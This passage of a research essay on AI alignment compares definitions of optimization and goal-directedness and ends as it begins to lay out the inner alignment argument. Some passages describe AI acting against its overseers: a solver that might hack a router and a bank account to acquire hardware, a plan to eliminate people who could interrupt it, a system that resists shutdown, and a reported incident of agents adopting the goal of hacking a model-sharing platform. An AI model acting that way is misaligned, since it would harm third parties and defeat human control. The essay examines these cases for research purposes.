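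The essay also makes predictions that could prove it wrong. It predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover the standard algorithm for solving them. In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The algorithm finds the best value for a limit of one kilogram, then two, and so on, building each answer from earlier ones. The same commenter expected the network to rediscover the algorithm if it had more layers than the largest weight, presumably because each layer could then handle one step. The essay also predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits to choose moves in chess and in Go, although a single search algorithm could handle both games.

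If the essay is right, there will be no clear moment at which networks start to search. It suggests that GPT-2 does a little mesa-optimization, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more still. This fits awkwardly with its claim that the grandmaster is *not* optimizing during that one second, because it calls the same kind of process mesa-optimization in a network and only an approximation of optimization in a person. A yes-or-no definition forces a choice between the two labels, but in a case like this the choice doesn't seem to matter much. The essay is more concerned with how far ahead a network can plan, because a network that searches only a step or two ahead probably couldn't carry out a plan with catastrophic results.

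## How does searching among options differ from steering the world?

A heat-seeking missile can reliably reach its target without searching among options. Under the 2019 definition, a missile that never compares options isn't an optimizer. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski treats it as a different type of optimizer, one that steers through the world instead of picking from a set of candidates.

### Many tries or one

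Demski's standard example of selection is simulated annealing. This search algorithm makes random changes to a candidate, such as a set of neural network parameters, and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck on a local peak. It can construct any candidate in the space and get direct feedback on it. Trying one candidate doesn't change how good the next one is. Bad candidates along the way do no harm because only the final output matters.

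A missile flies only one route, so it has none of these advantages. Each turn affects which later turns are possible, and the outcome is certain only once the flight is over. *Control vs Selection*, a 2024 essay, describes how someone could find the same target by selection, searching for it with a hypothetical device that can teleport them to any point in space and back.

The difference also affects measurement. We can measure the annealing program's optimization in bits by comparing its output with randomly drawn candidates. For the missile, we have to choose a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, such as a missile with its fins locked or no missile at all. We may also have to decide what the missile's objective is, because a controller need not contain a statement of it. Demski calls the first situation fairly objective and the second very subjective.

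### From bottle caps to chess programs

Demski uses five examples to ask when a powerful controller becomes an "agent": a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, a guided missile and a chess program. Unlike the cap, a thermostat senses and corrects something, but it can do this without storing a target temperature. If many sensors drove many heaters and vents through a web of connections, the room could settle at a steady temperature that no single part represented. Demski puts plants in this category but still considers them relatively agent-like.

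A guided missile can steer by a formula, such as turning at a fixed multiple of the rate at which the direction to the target is changing. Demski isn't sure how real missiles work, but imagines one that also uses a simple model of the world to track the target and has an objective represented within that model. This missile meets most of the 2019 definition, but it lacks a "goal" in the definition's sense because it calculates its next turn directly, without comparing options.

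The chess program is a controller that chooses its moves by search, so it also fits the 2019 definition. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before this point. Someone might even invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and complicated feedback systems a high one, whether or not they search.

One of the 2019 paper's authors wondered how far a system could get without search. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, this author expected a rocket to need search if it had to pick a good target for itself and plan a path around countermeasures. The reply was that this seemed possible but extremely unclear, since nobody had defined "search" well enough to say how sophisticated a system could be without it. (In the same exchange, Demski used the name "mesa-controllers" for trained systems that steer without searching.)

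### Searches inside controllers, and the reverse

According to Demski, the best way we know of to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The controller searches a model of its environment for a good plan, then carries the plan out. One can judge it as a selector by whether it finds plans that score highly in its model, and as a controller by whether those plans work. A route planner with an outdated map might find the shortest route on the map but send the driver to a bridge that closed last year.

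Demski considers mixing up selection and control a serious mistake, partly because doing so confuses a map with the territory it describes. A commenter added that if a system's model is wrong enough, the system may search internally for good plans without optimizing anything in its surroundings.

A search can also produce a controller. Engineers who train a robot's network in a physics simulation can easily try a huge number of parameter settings, but the finished robot can take only one path through a real room. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that the mismatch can go in either direction. A person can search through designs and build a thermostat, while reinforcement learning, which the reviewer counts as control, can produce a network that searches. So the type of optimizer used in training doesn't determine what type the trained network will be.

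Finally, a search can itself need steering. If each evaluation takes a lot of computing time, the algorithm has to choose carefully what to evaluate next, because it can't recover time spent on a bad choice. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, build a model of where good candidates are likely to be and use it to choose new ones. When evaluations take long enough, it may be worth searching for a good plan for the next few. That search is then part of a controller, which is itself part of the original search. Whether a system is a selector or a controller therefore depends on which task is meant.

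### Attempts to draw the line

Demski offers no formal definition, but tests three possible ones.

Perfect feedback about each option doesn't distinguish selection from control. Many searches have imperfect feedback. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small sample of the data at each step, and a chess program looks some way ahead to estimate the quality of a move, which it can't measure directly. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Feedback is still relevant because the effort needed to evaluate options affects how a system can choose. If evaluation takes no effort, the system can check every option and output the best. If it takes unlimited effort, the system has to commit to one option without testing any, just as a controller does.

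Another possible distinction is that in selection, earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are. The multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a counterexample. Suppose one machine pays $1 on 40 percent of pulls and another pays $1 on 60 percent, and a gambler doesn't know which is which. The odds never change, so no pull affects the value of a later one. If only the final answer mattered, the gambler could pull each machine 50 times and then name the better one. But the gambler keeps the winnings, so 50 pulls on the worse machine cost $10 on average compared with the better one. Demski counts this as control because every choice brings a real gain or loss as well as information.

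That suggests the third definition, which Demski thinks is the best of the three. Selection is *offline*, meaning that only the end result matters, and control is *online*, meaning that each result matters as it comes. A company can let a network perform terribly for millions of training steps in its own data center, but it wouldn't want to train one from scratch on a website that customers are using. Natural selection is the counterexample, because Demski considers it obviously a selection process, yet it looks more online than offline.

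Demski then suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. Calling something a selection process means that internally it has a space of options, tries them and evaluates them, while calling it a controller describes only how effective it is. Researchers can analyze almost any system either way. They view a training algorithm from outside when they ask how well its one finished network will do on new data, and they view a controller from inside when they look for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans.

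One of the 2019 paper's authors liked this idea in a comment on the essay and connected it to the paper's terms. The mesa-objective comes from viewing a trained system as a selector, while the *behavioral objective*, the objective its outward behavior appears to serve, comes from viewing it as a controller.

This explains why a chess program seems to be both, but the explanation is incomplete. We can ask how well a thermostat controls a room's temperature, whatever is inside the thermostat. But saying that it scores candidates is a claim about its mechanism, and that claim is false. Demski is "still somewhat confused" about the issue at the end of the essay.

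### Searching a map or the territory

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, proposed that the important difference is where the options are. A person planning a trip searches through options in a model, while a thermostat, or water flowing downhill, optimizes things in the world directly.

In Wentworth's example, someone searches a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. Suppose the reference weighs 5 kilograms and the rocks weigh 4.1, 6.3, 4.8 and 4.5. With a balance scale, the person can find the right rock without learning what any rock weighs. They compare each rock with the reference and discard it if it is heavier. Otherwise they compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. They keep the 4.1, discard the 6.3, replace the 4.1 with the 4.8, and discard the 4.5 because it is lighter than the 4.8.

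Alternatively, they could weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on those numbers. They would then also have to find the actual rock that weighs 4.8 kilograms. The algorithm is the same in both cases, and only the things it works on differ.

Someone can fill in the spreadsheet before knowing the task and then use it for many tasks, such as finding the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. The balance scale's advantage is that it needs fewer assumptions, and it can't go wrong because of a typing error or a lost label. Feedback controllers have the same advantage, since many work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong. The spreadsheet is also useful only for questions that its contents can answer. As one commenter noted, a list of weights doesn't help anyone find the most beautiful rock.

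Wentworth claims that this is usually the right distinction behind the intuitions about selection and control, because alternatives that never happened exist only in a model. But the rock pile example shows that the two distinctions differ. The person with the balance scale works entirely in the territory, yet tries many candidates, compares them and keeps the best, which is selection by Demski's description.

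Some readers doubted that the boundary is sharp. One objected that a map is also a physical thing, so the two methods differ only in where they store information. Another gave the example of someone who uses a phone map to get near an ice cream stand and then looks around for it. The person's brain combines the phone map and what they see into one picture of where to go, so in a sense the whole search takes place in a map. These objections show that many real systems mix the two methods, but a system that has built a reusable model can still do things that a system without one can't.

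*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) extends Demski's distinction to human lives. Ngo argues that an agent's goal is often more like a model of how it wants the world to be than a score for every possible world. A rocket locked on a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances. Ngo thinks that people do something similar when they are close to a goal, as when a chief executive tries to keep a company growing steadily. A high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to do that and first has to select a plan.

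This makes selection look like the outer loop and control like the inner one. Ngo suggests that another loop of control may lie outside both, because people choose plans that fit their idea of who they are and keep adjusting their lives to maintain that idea.

A commenter objected that choosing a career is still control in Demski's sense, since the student can have only one. A dancer who learned six dances and asked a coach to pick the best would be closer to selection. This is true of the career itself, but a student who imagines several careers and compares them is also selecting within a model, which makes this another case of a search inside a controller. Ngo's distinction depends on how far away the goal is, whereas Demski's depends on how many real attempts the system gets.

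### Is natural selection an optimizer in the way a planner is?

Hubinger and colleagues use natural selection as their main real-life example of a base optimizer, but it fits their own definition badly, as Fowler argues in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*. A programmer training a network can point to the code for the loss function, but nothing in nature contains a representation of fitness that one could point to.

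Fowler also argues that natural selection has no fixed target. A ball rolling down a hillside with a lot of friction keeps getting lower until it stops, so it never returns to where it began, but evolution can go in circles. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. In competition for mates, orange tends to beat blue, blue to beat yellow, and yellow to beat orange, so each color becomes common in turn. No fixed score for the colors could explain this, because a color's fitness depends on which lizards are already there.

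A commenter replied that neither point matters much. This line of computer code contains no objective:

`y *= 1.5 - x * y * y / 2`

The line of code performs one step of Newton's method for finding $1/\sqrt{x}$. With $x = 4$ and a starting guess of 0.3, repeating the line gives about 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and then the answer, 0.500. The process reliably reduces the error $|x - 1/y^2|$, although the code never calculates it. The commenter suggested that an objective need not appear explicitly, as long as someone can work it out fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, without first running the whole process.

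On the moving target, the commenter cited AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its opponent and the best way to play changed throughout training, but the training was still clearly optimization. Fowler conceded much of the argument and agreed that the explicit-representation requirement probably needs changing. But a difference remained, because a programmer can change what AlphaZero's training optimizes for by altering a few bits that define checkmate, while redirecting evolution would require changing the environment.

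Demski's own list of features is also hard to apply. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* checked natural selection against it and found only one clear match, direct feedback on each candidate. Natural selection can't construct arbitrary organisms, because it modifies existing ones. Earlier results affect later ones, since organisms are part of each other's environment, and there is no final output. Wentworth adds that evolution tries only a tiny part of the space of possible DNA sequences. A stretch of 100 DNA letters has about $10^{60}$ possible versions. But this doesn't distinguish evolution from ordinary search algorithms, because simulated annealing also tries only a tiny part of its space.

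Natural selection differs from a planner mainly in that it makes no predictions. A planner can reject a bad plan without carrying it out, but natural selection can only test an organism that actually lives. *Optimization*, a LessWrong wiki entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, overlooks this difference. It says that an optimization process searches for actions and plans *predicted* to hit a target, then counts natural selection as an optimizer with an "implicit preference" for better replicators. Natural selection has that preference in some sense, but it doesn't predict which organisms will replicate better.

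Natural selection is an optimizer in the sense that it generates variants and keeps those that do well, but not in the stronger sense that a planner is. The weaker sense is enough for the analogy with machine learning, because a base optimizer only has to favor some designs over others according to their results, as evolution did when it produced human brains.

### Solving a problem or pushing the world

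Skalse's essay *Two senses of “optimizer”* came out less than three months after Demski's and split the word slightly differently. In the first sense, an optimizer is a system that solves a computational optimization problem. In the second, it is a system that pushes its environment in some direction. Skalse proposes calling the second kind "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", and the first can conveniently be called a "solver".

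A linear-program solver is a solver and nothing more. It maximizes or minimizes a simple sum under constraints. For example, suppose a bakery earns $3 on a loaf and $5 on a cake. A loaf takes one hour of work and a cake takes two, and the bakery has ten hours and enough flour for six loaves. With $x$ loaves and $y$ cakes, the problem is to

$$\text{maximize } 3x + 5y \quad\text{with}\quad x + 2y \le 10,\quad x \le 6,\quad x, y \ge 0$$

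The program's answer is six loaves and two cakes, for $28. If someone connected its output to a robot's motors, there would be no reason to expect the numbers 6 and 2 to move the robot anywhere useful, unless the connection was designed in a particularly clever way.

Skalse's opposite case is a tabular reinforcement learner, which keeps a table of situations and actions and updates it based on the rewards it receives. After enough practice, it systematically pushes its environment toward high-reward states, but according to Skalse it runs no internal optimization algorithm. The example works best if the finished table lists only one action for each situation. Many such systems instead store an estimated value for every action and pick the highest, which is a very small search.

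Skalse objects that some arguments about AI safety switch from one sense to the other. The main example is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about "tool AI", software that is supposed to solve problems without acting as an agent. Bostrom supposes that sophisticated software might plan its own search, deciding where to look and how to use its computing power. It might then find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. The passage starts with a powerful solver and ends with a system that acts on the world. Skalse says it doesn't explain how one becomes the other, and knows of no good argument that a solver would start acting on the world merely by becoming powerful.

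### Can a solver turn into something that acts?

One commenter answered that the two senses of "optimizer" are not separate, because every computation is physical. In this view, a solver already optimizes its environment because it runs by rearranging matter in a computer, and only the engineers' guardrails keep the effects small.

Skalse had anticipated something like this by comparing two computers, one that solves huge linear programs very quickly and another that solves linear programs but also tries to stop people from turning it off. These are clearly different, and the first might even be the better solver. Skalse accepted that the distinction could be "leaky" in particular cases, but thought that was a reason to examine each case carefully. Another commenter distinguished changing the world from optimizing it. A program might blow a fuse every time it runs, but it is goal-directed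 only if it systematically brings about some state of its surroundings.

A more specific reply was meant to supply the step missing from Bostrom's argument. Suppose a solver searches for the *program* that will answer its question fastest, predicts how long each candidate will take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. That program might act on the world to solve the original problem sooner. It could make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, use them to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account, and order better hardware.

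Skalse answered that this depends on the system's design, since an AI may contain an optimization algorithm that cannot access what the rest of the AI knows about the world. The commenter agreed that one design would avoid this particular problem. If the solver estimated speed with a fixed formula, as computer scientists do when they count a program's steps, new hardware would not improve a program's score.

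The subject of a solver's problem may matter more than the solver's power. In a short review of the essay, Rohin Shah imagined encoding the workings of the world as a logic problem and asking a very powerful solver for actions that would achieve some goal, which he thought would look like goal-directed optimization. When someone asked about a solver that found the plan but didn't carry it out, Shah said it seemed more like the kind that searches among options. Another commenter, Viliam, argued that people will want solvers that model the world because they are the most useful. For example, an AI looking for a cancer cure should take account of pain, cost and side effects, and an AI that can model all that may also notice that nobody gets cured if someone switches it off. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system producing such plans would behave like a goal-directed one, and saw no conflict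 with the essay.

In the most convincing reply, a commenter wrote that a solver generally won't rewrite itself into a goal-directed system, but gradient descent can change it from outside. The commenter expected many systems to be solvers early in training and goal-directed later, and Skalse agreed. This explains how a solver could become goal-directed, which greater power alone doesn't, but it makes the danger depend on whether training favors systems that influence their environment. When someone cited evolution as a precedent, Skalse replied that evolution selected organisms for their ability to affect their surroundings, not for their ability to solve abstract problems, so it is unclear how far one can generalize from it.

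### Where the distinctions come apart

In the comments on Skalse's essay, Demski wrote that it drew pretty much the same distinction as selection versus control, with a more focused definition. For the typical cases this is right, since a linear-program solver is on one side of both and a thermostat is on the other. Less typical cases separate them, along with Wentworth's:

| System | Tries many candidates? | Works on a model? | Pushes its surroundings toward an outcome? |
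|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Linear-program solver | Usually | Yes | No |
| Finding a peak with one formula | No | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess program during a game | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the board |

You can find the peak of a curve by setting its slope to zero. This solves an optimization problem, so it is optimization in Skalse's computational sense, but it doesn't involve trying candidates. Natural selection tries many candidates, but nobody has given it a problem to compute. A search algorithm has to steer in Demski's sense when it decides what to evaluate next, because it can't get wasted time back, yet it may affect nothing outside the computer.

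Confusing selection with control also leads to practical mistakes. Demski observed that computer scientists often invent a method for control and then "improve" it in ways that make sense only for selection. This happens easily because they test the method in a simulation, where they have direct access to the environment. An algorithm that finds a good route by restarting the simulation 10,000 times may get an excellent score, but it is little use to a robot that cannot undo a fall and try again.

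## Can behavior alone make something an optimizer?

Demski judges a controller by how well it steers, whatever is inside it. Under the simplest definition based on this idea, a system optimizes for some quantity G if G is higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random instead. This definition can be applied without looking inside the system, which is convenient for neural networks because their internals are hard to read.

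### Bottle caps, livers and a Go master

Filan's counterexample to definitions of this kind is a bottle cap, which passes the test because without it the water would spill or evaporate. One could reply that a cap is too simple to count, since "a rigid object of this shape" describes it better than any goal does, so Filan added the human liver. The test implies that a liver optimizes for its owner's bank balance. Without a liver, the person would die and stop earning, and given how the rest of the body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the person's income further.

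The test can also reject real optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Frankfurt cases are thought experiments about moral responsibility. In one, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have avoided shooting him.

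In Filan's version, someone plays Go by imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make winning more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind them and will take over if they vanish or start playing badly. Suppose the player has a 60 percent chance of winning and Shin would have a 99 percent chance. Removing the player would then raise their side's chance of winning, so the test implies that the player is optimizing to lose.

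A reader replied that the player is optimizing poorly for "my side wins" but well for "I win by myself". But if goals can be arbitrarily specific, any behavior will fit some goal, so this reply needs a rule that favors simple goals. It also has to allow for mistaken beliefs. The reader imagined a woman who loves paintings and regularly presses a button that destroys them, because everyone has given her convincing evidence that it creates them. Judged only by its effects, her behavior suggests that she wants to destroy paintings.

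### The behavioral objective

Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioral objective more formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a system's behavior.

Arguably, every object has a behavioral objective. For any system, one can define a score that is 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. A brick or a bottle cap always scores 1, but that doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A useful behavioral objective has to be simpler than a list of everything the system does. Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers to have more meaningful behavioral objectives, because a single criterion selects their outputs.

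A brick has no mesa-objective, because nothing inside it selects among outputs. Even when a system has a mesa-objective, a limited record of its behavior may not reveal that objective, as with the maze agent that saw only red doors in training.

### Systems that return to a target

One reader of Filan's bottle cap essay imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, which stays on only if nobody unscrews it.

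Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* by this kind of robustness. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, which has slope $4x(x^2-2)$. With a learning rate of 0.05, each step is

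$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.05\cdot 4x(x^2-2)$$

Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413 and so on, approaching 1.414. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites its estimate with 2, the next step gives 1.2, and the program goes on to the right answer as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed an important variable mid-run.

The optimizing system here is the whole physical computer running the program, and the target states are those in which its memory holds the square root of 2. Some starting estimates lie outside the basin, although the essay says any will do. An estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, and at this learning rate an estimate of 5 produces larger and larger numbers. The system is also robust only to changes in the estimate, because scrambling the program's code would probably stop the calculation.

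The same analysis applies to things that aren't computers:

| System | Possible target | Disturbance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball at the bottom | Someone moves it uphill | It rolls back down |
| Builders, materials and a blueprint on a sealed site | A finished house | Someone removes walls at night | The builders replace them |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside the bottle | Someone moves a water molecule outside | It stays outside |
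| Satellite | Its current orbit | Someone nudges it | It stays in a new orbit |

The ball and the building site are optimizing systems, and the bottle and the satellite are not. The bottle also fails because the water stays where it already was, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

Flint includes the ball but treats optimization as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The valley with the robot can recover from more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly. It is also easier to redirect, since changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make the robot take the ball to the top instead.

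Flint doesn't try to divide every system into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. A tree can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, but no single part controls its growth. Someone earning money is part of an optimizing system that needs a liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Filan thinks the definition handles the Go player well too, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

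This fits poorly with inner alignment, which concerns one component, the trained network. To address this, one reader suggested calling a program goal-directed if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimizing system with an interesting target.

### Entropy, evaporation and learning

By the second law of thermodynamics, any closed system eventually becomes disordered, so none stays at its target forever. If the building site stayed sealed, the house would eventually decay until only a uniform mixture of gases remained. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. This seems harmless, since physicists often study steady states that won't last forever.

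Flint says the universe isn't optimizing for disorder, or is doing so only extremely weakly, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered. The target set would therefore be almost as large as the basin.

Another commenter pointed out that if the bottle cap has water *in* it, the water evaporates, so the cap tends toward being dry from many starting states. A rule against processes that increase entropy wouldn't solve this, because humans and robots also increase the entropy of their surroundings when they work. Flint answered that the original example was about a cap on a bottle, but agreed that a container built to evaporate water and collect it in one place would be an optimizing system. Such a container, like the ball, would have nothing resembling agency.

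A critical review published with the essay argues that the definition is too broad for thinking about AI risk. It says an optimizing system is what mathematicians already call a system with an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't change where it ends up. Its main objection is that the definition doesn't require learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, infectious bacteria and runaway global warming also count as optimization risks, although they call for very different solutions. The objection seems right for AI, because returning to a target after a push is much easier than reaching it in unfamiliar surroundings.

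### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different behavioral test, based on what helps an observer make predictions. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting from the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup instead.

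The physical stance works better for a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The intentional stance works better for AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and informative. The intentional stance can therefore be useful for a system that doesn't search at all. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the stance increasingly useful for predicting AI agents. Its example is an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

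Both the stone and AlphaGo come from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior}) = \frac{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{agent})+P(\text{behavior}\mid\text{device})}$$

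Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices.

"Agents and Devices" used the movements of a triangle on a grid with four colored balloons to calculate whether the triangle was more likely to be an agent or a device. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, while a device reacted only to its last move and the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

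Whether something looked like an agent or a device depended on which descriptions the experimenters allowed. One triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then change goals. It looked like a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but like an agent if they could switch. Random movement was rated 92 percent likely to come from a device, although neither description fit it well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and they use the phrase "a relative definition of agency" in their title.

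### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a more general measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

To make predictions, they need a model of how something pursues a goal imperfectly. For each level of success, they use the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible. If there is only one decision, the probability of an action $a$ with expected utility $U(a)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. In the standard setting for sequences of decisions, the score is

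$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual behavior and $\pi_\beta$ is the model's prediction of it. At step $t$, the system is in state $s_t$ and takes one of $n_t$ available actions, $a_t$.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes toward the side with cheese 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives the mouse an 80 percent chance of going toward the cheese. Its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores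 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and its behavior is just as predictable.

A mouse that moves at random scores zero. So does any mouse in a maze with no cheese, because nothing it does can affect whether it gets some. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that a mouse in such a maze may still be looking for cheese, even though it scores the same as one that wanders aimlessly. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of evidence. A zero means that the chosen variables provide no evidence of the goal in question, but the system may be pursuing something that nobody measured.

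The trivial objective also returns if the chosen variables include the system's own actions. Any system whose actions are fully determined by its situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would reveal little. Very easy goals can make the score too low instead. In a small grid experiment, enlarging the goal area lowered the score of an agent that played perfectly, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

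### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

MEG doesn't separate goals from skill, so a mouse with a poor sense of smell scores low however much it wants cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses the abilities that it has:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

$R$ is the system's average performance, $R_0$ is the average for random actions, and $R_c$ is what the system could average if it used its abilities fully. The 80 percent mouse averages 0.6, and random movement averages 0. If the mouse could have found the cheese every time, it scores 0.6. If its nose is right only 80 percent of the time, it scores 1, because it did as well as it could. A score of 0 now means performance no better than chance, and the mouse that always runs away gets a negative score instead of a high one.

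Estimating $R_c$ is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues had language models build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. The researchers tested skills such as estimating heights and planning separately, then simulated how well a model would do if it combined them fully. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had misjudged the model's abilities.

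A system's beliefs matter as well as its abilities, as with the woman and her button. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids with walls. They then trained a second, small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

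The evidence is suggestive at best and doesn't establish that the model uses this map to choose its moves. With only four possible moves, some matches could be coincidences, and the real grid still predicted the model's moves slightly better overall, at about 87 percent against 82.5 percent. Early attempts to change the model's behavior by altering its internal activity at a single layer also failed.

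*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test for AI regulation that relies more on behavior, Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test. It grades a system on qualities such as purpose and foresight. It scores purpose by whether the system keeps to its goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to divert it. But the description of the lowest grade for purpose begins "No goal representation", which is a claim about internals that behavior alone can't confirm.

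### Predicting behavior in a new setting

Behavioral definitions apply to anything one can observe, such as a mouse, a company or a neural network, and researchers can use them without understanding how networks work inside. MacDermott and colleagues thought in 2024 that examining a network's internals might eventually work better, but that behavioral measures were more practical for the time being. Rajcic and Søgaard found that reading goals from internals isn't easy. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only their weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. This counts against simple classifiers of raw weights, though more careful methods might still succeed.

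The main drawback of relying on behavior is that it may not show what a system will do when circumstances change. Even two nearly identical systems can get very different MEG scores if they make different first moves and then spend their time in different parts of the environment.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved how far this problem goes. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients, whose blood pressure varies. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. Two models of how the disease works fit the original data perfectly but disagree about the new patients:

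| Patients | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The AI might be using either model, so someone who has watched it treat a million of the original patients still can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

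Observers can sometimes rule out certain choices if the new condition was already common in the original data. But if the AI's inputs indicate only that something has changed, and not how, its past behavior doesn't rule out any choice.

Experiments can help distinguish a goal from a fixed habit. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' earlier definition of an agent as a system that would change its behavior if it knew that its actions had different effects. If someone rearranged the mouse's maze so that going left led to the right-hand side, a mouse that wanted cheese would learn to reverse its turns, while one with a fixed habit would not. Bellot and colleagues likewise prove that observing an AI in several environments narrows down what it might do in another.

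All these predictions assume that observers know what the AI is trying to achieve. If it has learned a substitute for the intended goal, they also need to know how closely the two are related. Bellot and colleagues show that without any assumptions about that relationship, observers can't infer anything about what the AI will choose in a new setting.

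## Which sense does the inner alignment argument need?

Matthew Barnett, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, proposed a maze game in 2019 in which an agent might learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. The agent collects keys, uses them to open chests, and earns a reward for each chest. In the training mazes, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so picking up another key always helps. An agent trained there may come to treat keys as valuable in themselves. In a maze with many keys and few chests, it would then keep collecting keys it cannot use.

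### The argument in six steps

The inner alignment argument generalizes from cases like this:

1. Training adjusts a network to score well on a base objective over a limited set of examples.
2. Several goals fit those examples about equally well, and some of them call for different behavior elsewhere.
3. Training may therefore produce a network whose goal differs from the base objective.
4. In some new setting, the network is still highly capable.
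5. It uses its capabilities there to pursue the goal it learned in training.
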